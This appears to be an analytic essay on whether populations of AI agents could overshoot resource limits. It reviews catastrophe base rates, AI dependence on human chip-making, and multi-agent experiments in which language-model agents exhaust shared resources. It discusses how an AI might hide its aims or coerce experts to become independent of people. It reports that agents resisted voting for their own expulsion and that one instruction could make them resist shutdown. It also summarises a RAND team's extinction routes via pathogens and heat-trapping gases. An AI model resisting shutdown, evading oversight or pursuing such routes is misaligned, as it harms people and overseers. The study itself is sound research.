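To estimate the chance of a human catastrophe, Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years, or about one every 50 years. From the distribution of death tolls, he estimates that an event killing at least 10% happens about once every 500 years. That gives about a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years, before he makes any allowance for AI.

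The estimate for the larger events is uncertain because it comes from a fitted curve. Steinhardt's list goes back to 230 BC and includes 17 events that killed at least 1% of the world's population, but only two that killed more than 10%. The Plague of Justinian killed an estimated 15% in the sixth century, and the Black Death killed 27% in the fourteenth. Counting those two directly gives a rate of about one every 1,000 years, half of Steinhardt's figure. But earlier records are less complete, so the direct count may be too low.

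Steinhardt's 17 events include five epidemics, eight famines and four wars. He groups epidemics with invasive species as "novel, highly adapted, self-replicating organisms", one of three main sources of catastrophe, along with large natural events and organised groups of people. New technology by itself doesn't worry him much, because none of the many technologies in history has caused a catastrophe on this scale. He worries about AI because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and perhaps coordinate in very large groups, and people have not adapted to it. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance over 25 years.

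The phrase "highly adapted" favours the second view. Plague, smallpox and influenza, which caused four of the five epidemics on Steinhardt's list, all persisted after their worst outbreaks. Plague had a reservoir in rodents, so it didn't depend on people to survive. No germ on the list spread rapidly, killed a large part of humanity and then died out because it had run short of victims.

Invaders contributed to most recorded extinctions, but very few invaders have caused one. Steinhardt's reasoning about self-replicators overlooks a similar gap. Self-copying organisms caused the two deadliest events on his list, but people encounter new organisms all the time, and hardly any have killed 1% of humanity. To estimate how dangerous a new self-replicator is, Steinhardt would also need to count those that had little effect, most of which left no record. The base rates alone therefore can't support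 his extra 10 points for AI, which are a personal judgement.

We also can't use history to estimate the risk of the worst outcome, human extinction, because anyone alive to look back would find no such event, whether the risk had been tiny or they had been lucky. We can get some idea of the risk from other species, but we know about many of their extinctions only from fossils, which rarely show whether the last members starved, fell ill or lost out to a newcomer.

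## Would AI agents stop at the limits of their environment?

The reindeer of St Matthew Island couldn't know that the lichen would run out. AI agents might well know what their survival depends on, which would give them a reason to be careful. Whether this knowledge would prevent overshoot depends partly on how soon their mistakes harm them and on what other agents do.

### What AI would lose without people

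AI Impacts bases its case for caution on the human work and skills that an AI would lose if it killed everyone. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. They also make the processors that AI systems run on, which last about five to seven years. Only a few companies, scattered around the world, can perform each step of that manufacturing. Many of the skills exist only in engineers' heads, learned from other engineers, and organisations that tried to copy them have struggled.

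A clever AI might work out how to do these jobs itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI practising chip-making far more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. Capable robot hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have good hands and still need a long time to learn a skilled trade. The AI could try to persuade or force experts to work for it, but it would need a large number of them, in many countries. One reader objected that AI Impacts overstates these obstacles because it never tries to solve them as an AI would.

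An AI might not need to hide its preparations. If robots could run data centres and factories more cheaply than people, companies would buy them, and AI could become independent through ordinary trade. For that independence, the robots would also have to build more robots and make new chips, and the chips would probably be the hardest part.

An AI that acted sooner could try to run on what people left behind. Rooftop solar panels can last 25 years or more, but salvaged processors would fail much earlier. Robots built from scrap might also work less well than the ones that built them. If each robot made 0.9 working successors on average before it broke down, a thousand robots would dwindle to about 350 after ten generations, just as an infection with an R0 below 1 dies out.

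A break in the supply of chips could also take years to show its full effect. Suppose every processor lasts exactly six years, and factories double their output every year until production suddenly stops. Most processors would then be fairly new.

| Years after production stops | Processors still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 6 | 0% |

Agents that only counted working processors would notice little wrong for three years, and half of the original processors would fail in the sixth year. A planner that knew the processors' ages could predict the whole decline on the first day. Agents that were still multiplying would also be warned earlier, because they would run out of new machines to occupy.

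So dependence on people is reassuring only if the AI looks ahead and cares about the consequences. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might have no long-term goals, but replies that it would then also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. That is a fair answer to concerns about a scheming superintelligence, but it doesn't address the overshoot argument, in which no agent plans for the whole population.

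### Learning from mistakes

Agents that fail to foresee a limit might still learn from running into it. This works if the first signs of damage appear while the agents can still repair it.

Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each agent needs 7 tons a month to keep going, so together they need 35. The fish they leave each month double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. In the first month the agents take 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. If they notice the drop and take only 35 tons a month from then on, the lake recovers to 90 tons after one month and 100 after two. If they take 60 again, the lake holds only 40 tons in the third month. Even if they then take only the 35 tons they need, the remaining 5 grow to 10, which is too little to feed all five agents the month after.

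The point of no return is 70 tons, because the agents must leave at least 35 in the lake for it to grow back to 70. One month of overfishing leaves the lake above that point, and a second takes it well below. The agents therefore have one chance to learn. With savings they would have a second chance, because they could stop fishing for a month and let 40 tons grow back to 80.

Many of the limits on AI agents are easier to recover from than the lake's. An agent that runs out of computing time can wait for more, so it could learn by trial and error. It would learn too late if its first mistake led people to shut down every copy, or if the damage took years to appear.

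Even quick feedback helps only if agents respond to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks lasting 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities close to their targets, much as a body regulates its temperature. Going above or below a target reduced the model's reward, and the model received feedback on its reward after every step.

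The models often did well for a while, then kept adding to one quantity without limit and neglected the other. In one trial, GPT-4o mini added 15 units at step 31, 20 at step 32 and 25 at step 33. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, although it was already more than 10,000 above the target. Models that started doing this usually didn't recover.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may start to imitate their own recent actions, or revert to a tendency to maximise that they learned in training. If imitation is the cause, a record of past mistakes could make things worse, because the model would copy the mistakes.

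The same models did better on the task that most resembles overshoot, in which a single agent harvested a renewable resource. One model took too little and the other too much, but neither used up the resource. We can't estimate how often current agents would fail from ten trials per task with two small, older models, but the tests show that a model can repeat its mistake even when it receives clear feedback at every step.

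### When agents share the resource

Agents that understand a limit perfectly may still exceed it together. In the lake, a ton of fish left in the water becomes two tons the next month, as long as the stock is below the lake's maximum. But if five agents fish equally, an agent that leaves a ton can expect to catch a fifth of those two tons, or 0.4 tons, so it does better by taking the ton now. If all five left a ton, each would get two tons back. Copies of a single model tend to decide alike, so they have some reason to consider what happens if they all leave a ton.

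In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how copies of a language model share a resource. Their simulation, GovSim, has a lake like the one above, except that the agents don't need a minimum catch. It also has a pasture and a river that follow the same arithmetic. Each month, five copies privately chose how much to take, then saw one another's choices and talked. If the resource fell below 5 units, it collapsed for good. A group survived if the resource lasted 12 months.

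Most of the 15 models did badly. Groups running Llama-3-8B used everything up in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units on average. If each agent had taken 10 units per month, it could have had 120 over the year. GPT-4o did best, with its groups surviving in 8 of 15 runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4-turbo with 6.

Talking helped the agents limit their use of the resource. When Piatti and colleagues stopped them from communicating, the four most successful models overused it by about 22%. Groups also lasted four months longer on average when each agent had a reminder that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The reminder was meant to make agents consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. But it also gave them the sustainable limit, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate it.

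Good behaviour was also fragile. When a selfish newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

People seem to be better at stopping before they exhaust a shared resource. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language models picking apples from shared trees exhausted the supply before step 250. Human groups played a harder version, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. They reduced the number of apples to about a quarter of the starting level, but tended to leave at least one on each tree, and about 60% of the trees survived.

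### Repeats with newer models

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, repeated the idea with a shared store of electricity. Each run used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Every agent had spare power by day, needed power at night, and was told to keep its own supply going. The agents couldn't communicate. The store refilled by the same logistic rule that describes population growth, so it refilled fastest when half full.

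All three models used the store sustainably as long as demand was no higher than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 10% or 20% higher, they all took too much. With demand 20% higher, the average store had fallen below half full by rounds 5 to 7. Below that level, the store refills more slowly as it empties, so overuse makes itself worse. At a quarter full it refills at three quarters of its top speed, and at a tenth full at about a third.

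The agents could have kept the store going, for instance by cutting the flexible part of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish users would have preserved it if they valued power in each round at 95% of its value one round earlier. At that rate, power 14 rounds away still counts for about half as much as power now. The models behaved as if they valued future power less than this. The result is more hopeful than the usual story of selfish users ruining a shared resource, because more patient agents might have avoided the problem without becoming less selfish.

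In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share the fishing lake, each needing 7 tons of fish a month. The agents could govern themselves by writing laws as short computer programs, testing them and voting on them. Rehm ran eight fairly small or mid-sized models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each in every setting.

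When the lake could supply 50 tons a month, more than the 35 the agents needed, groups without laws finished with nobody starving in 21 of 40 runs, and groups with laws did so in 30. That difference could be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake's yield shrank to 28 tons, groups with laws succeeded once in 40 runs and groups without laws never did.

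Of these experiments, the shrinking lake comes closest to overshoot, because the agents had to live on savings, reduce their number or let someone starve. They often proposed expelling a member, but when a test run of the law showed who would be expelled, they passed it only 1.6% of the time. In a separate test, Rehm gave agents two forms of the same law. They voted for it 8% of the time if it would expel a named agent immediately, and 55% of the time if the expulsion would come later. Agents that had more time to reason succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, always by removing members.

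Expulsion may be easier to accept outside the game, because people can restart a stopped agent from a stored copy. A single sentence in the instructions could also raise the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Developers could use this sensitivity to wording to make agents accept being shut down, and a criminal could use it to make them resist.

Agents can also show restraint without considering the danger. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and let them pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool held less than 120 units at the end, a catastrophe would destroy everyone's savings with probability p. Each player keeps 20 units if everyone pays a fair share of 20, and an average of 40(1 − p) if nobody pays. Paying is therefore better for the group only if p is more than one half.

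Four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five paid even when there was no risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked them separately, several models correctly identified which choice would earn more at each level of risk, but they kept paying about the same. These groups would have avoided a disaster, but mostly out of habit, which protects agents only in environments that happen to suit it.

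Competition could also erode the habit. Within any one group, players who contribute less end up with more. When players in a population of six copied whoever earned most, the model that contributed least tended to take over, and groups failed more often. But in a population of 30 that mixed at random, the fair-share model won at moderate and high risk, because groups with more copies of it did better.

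The agents in this game shared more successfully than those with the electricity store, perhaps because they knew the target, while the electricity users had to work out how much they could safely take. If this explains the difference, telling agents their limits would be an easy and useful precaution wherever people know them.

### What small games leave out

None of these games lets agents multiply. Five agents that take 7 tons each use 35 tons, but if each starts another agent that takes the same amount, the ten use 70 tons. An AI population could therefore overshoot its supply even if every member consumed very little. To test for this, an experiment would have to let agents decide whether to start others that draw on the same supply.

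The games also use a handful of agents, mostly running small, cheap models. Larger models might plan better, and results since 2024 give some reason to think so. At least one agent lasted to the end in 72.5% of Rehm's runs without laws on the well-stocked lake, while the best model of 2024 reached 53% in GovSim, though the rules differ too much for a firm comparison. Huynh and colleagues chose cheap models because companies would plausibly use them to run large numbers of agents, so the results could matter even if the most capable models do better.

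GovSim also gives every agent the same right to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a version in which one agent may take everything that remains. This version is closer to a computer network, where whoever controls the main account can cut off everyone else. An agent with that much power could single-handedly protect the supply or exhaust it.

Agents would not necessarily improve with experience, either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that agents with longer memories can become less willing to cooperate. An agent that remembers being cheated has a reason to take its share first, and if its memory is long, it may keep doing so after the cheating has stopped.

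These experiments are good evidence that agents with harmless instructions sometimes ruin a resource they could have kept. They also suggest that communication, patience and a known limit can help. They can't establish how likely overshoot is on the internet, where agents might find a new supply, defenders might remove them, and people control most of what they need.

### Electricity, chips and money

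The growth equation in Crawley and Tanaka's theory leaves out shortages, but real agents need electricity, chips and money, and people supply all three. Electricity and money would normally limit growth early, because a data centre can't use electricity that the grid doesn't deliver, and a cloud company closes an account when nobody pays the bill. On St Matthew, by contrast, the herd could grow for years on lichen that had built up before it arrived.

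In another version of the argument, the AI industry itself overshoots. Rollo, in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". He blames an economy that pursues growth for its own sake, and quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal. In this version the population is made up of companies, and the premise that reward arrives before damage is much easier to defend. A company that builds quickly attracts customers and investors now, while much of the harm comes later and falls on other people.

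But Rollo mainly fears that the industry will build a superintelligence nobody can control, so his story ends more like the second view, with a capable newcomer pushing people aside. He gives no figures showing how close the industry is to running out of anything, and the industry version of overshoot is largely a reconstruction from his account of growth.

The main objection is that prices slow growth. When electricity or chips become scarce, they cost more, so companies notice the shortage before supplies run out, whereas reindeer had no such warning. Higher prices also encourage other companies to build power stations and chip factories, which raises the limit.

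Prices limit growth less effectively when construction takes years. A company may order a data centre because computing power is expensive, then find when it opens that all its competitors did the same. Similar delays can make a population overshoot what its environment can support. For data centres, the result would be a financial crash that cost investors money and workers their jobs. Unlike starvation in an overgrown population, though, the crash would leave the buildings and processors intact.

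Prices also determine who runs short first. In the following invented example, a region's data centres double their electricity use every two years, and power companies add 3 units of supply a year.

| Year | Total supply | Data centres | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 106 | 20 | 86 |
| 4 | 112 | 40 | 72 |
| 6 | 118 | 80 | 38 |

If the data centres can always outbid other users, they get everything they want for six years while everyone else loses more than half of their supply. Kirsten Stade, a reader of Rollo's article, had hoped that a lack of cheap energy would stop the industry, but she now expects technology companies to get the first claim on whatever is left. This supports the overshoot argument's last premise, that the harm reaches people before the population fails.

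Voters would object to blackouts, so governments would probably step in long before year 6. They could ration electricity or refuse to connect new data centres. They can also act before any shortage. Bloomington, Indiana, where Rollo sits on the city council, has passed a resolution for a moratorium on AI that matches people in every kind of thinking. One city can't stop companies from building elsewhere, and national governments may hesitate if they fear falling behind other countries.

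These constraints work on companies because companies have owners, bills and addresses, which an agent on a hijacked machine lacks. A higher electricity price wouldn't discourage the agent, because the machine's owner pays. The constraints on the industry are therefore poor evidence that feral agents would stop, though such agents would still depend on machines that people bought and could unplug.

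### What a crash would mean for people

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a small team that looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. He describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, and set aside whether it would want to.

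The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too numerous and too spread out. They considered disease a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

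Ordinary global warming would also leave places where people could live. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team estimated that a few hundred million tons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer says that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without human support. He says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. A population of agents that overshot the limits of its environment would have no plan to kill everyone, and it would fail when the people who maintained its machines could no longer do so. By Vermeer's criteria, overshoot would be very unlikely to cause extinction.

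The team was studying deliberate attempts, but species have caused extinctions without trying to. The gases are the most worrying case, because an industry could in principle release them as waste. It would have to keep releasing them on an enormous scale while people failed to stop it, and keep running as the society around it collapsed. An industry that still depended on people would probably break down first.

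Overshoot could do terrible harm without coming close to causing human extinction. If a collapse of electricity, payments and food deliveries killed one person in a hundred, about 80 million people would die, which would count as a catastrophe in Steinhardt's history. To cause this, the agents would only need to disrupt essential services for longer than people's supplies lasted, even if no agent aimed to cause it or could keep running without people.

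The effects of the crash would depend on what the agents had been doing. If they had only been stealing computing power, the owners would get their machines back. If hospitals and power companies had come to rely on them, the crash would be a second disaster, and people would have to restore those services without the agents.
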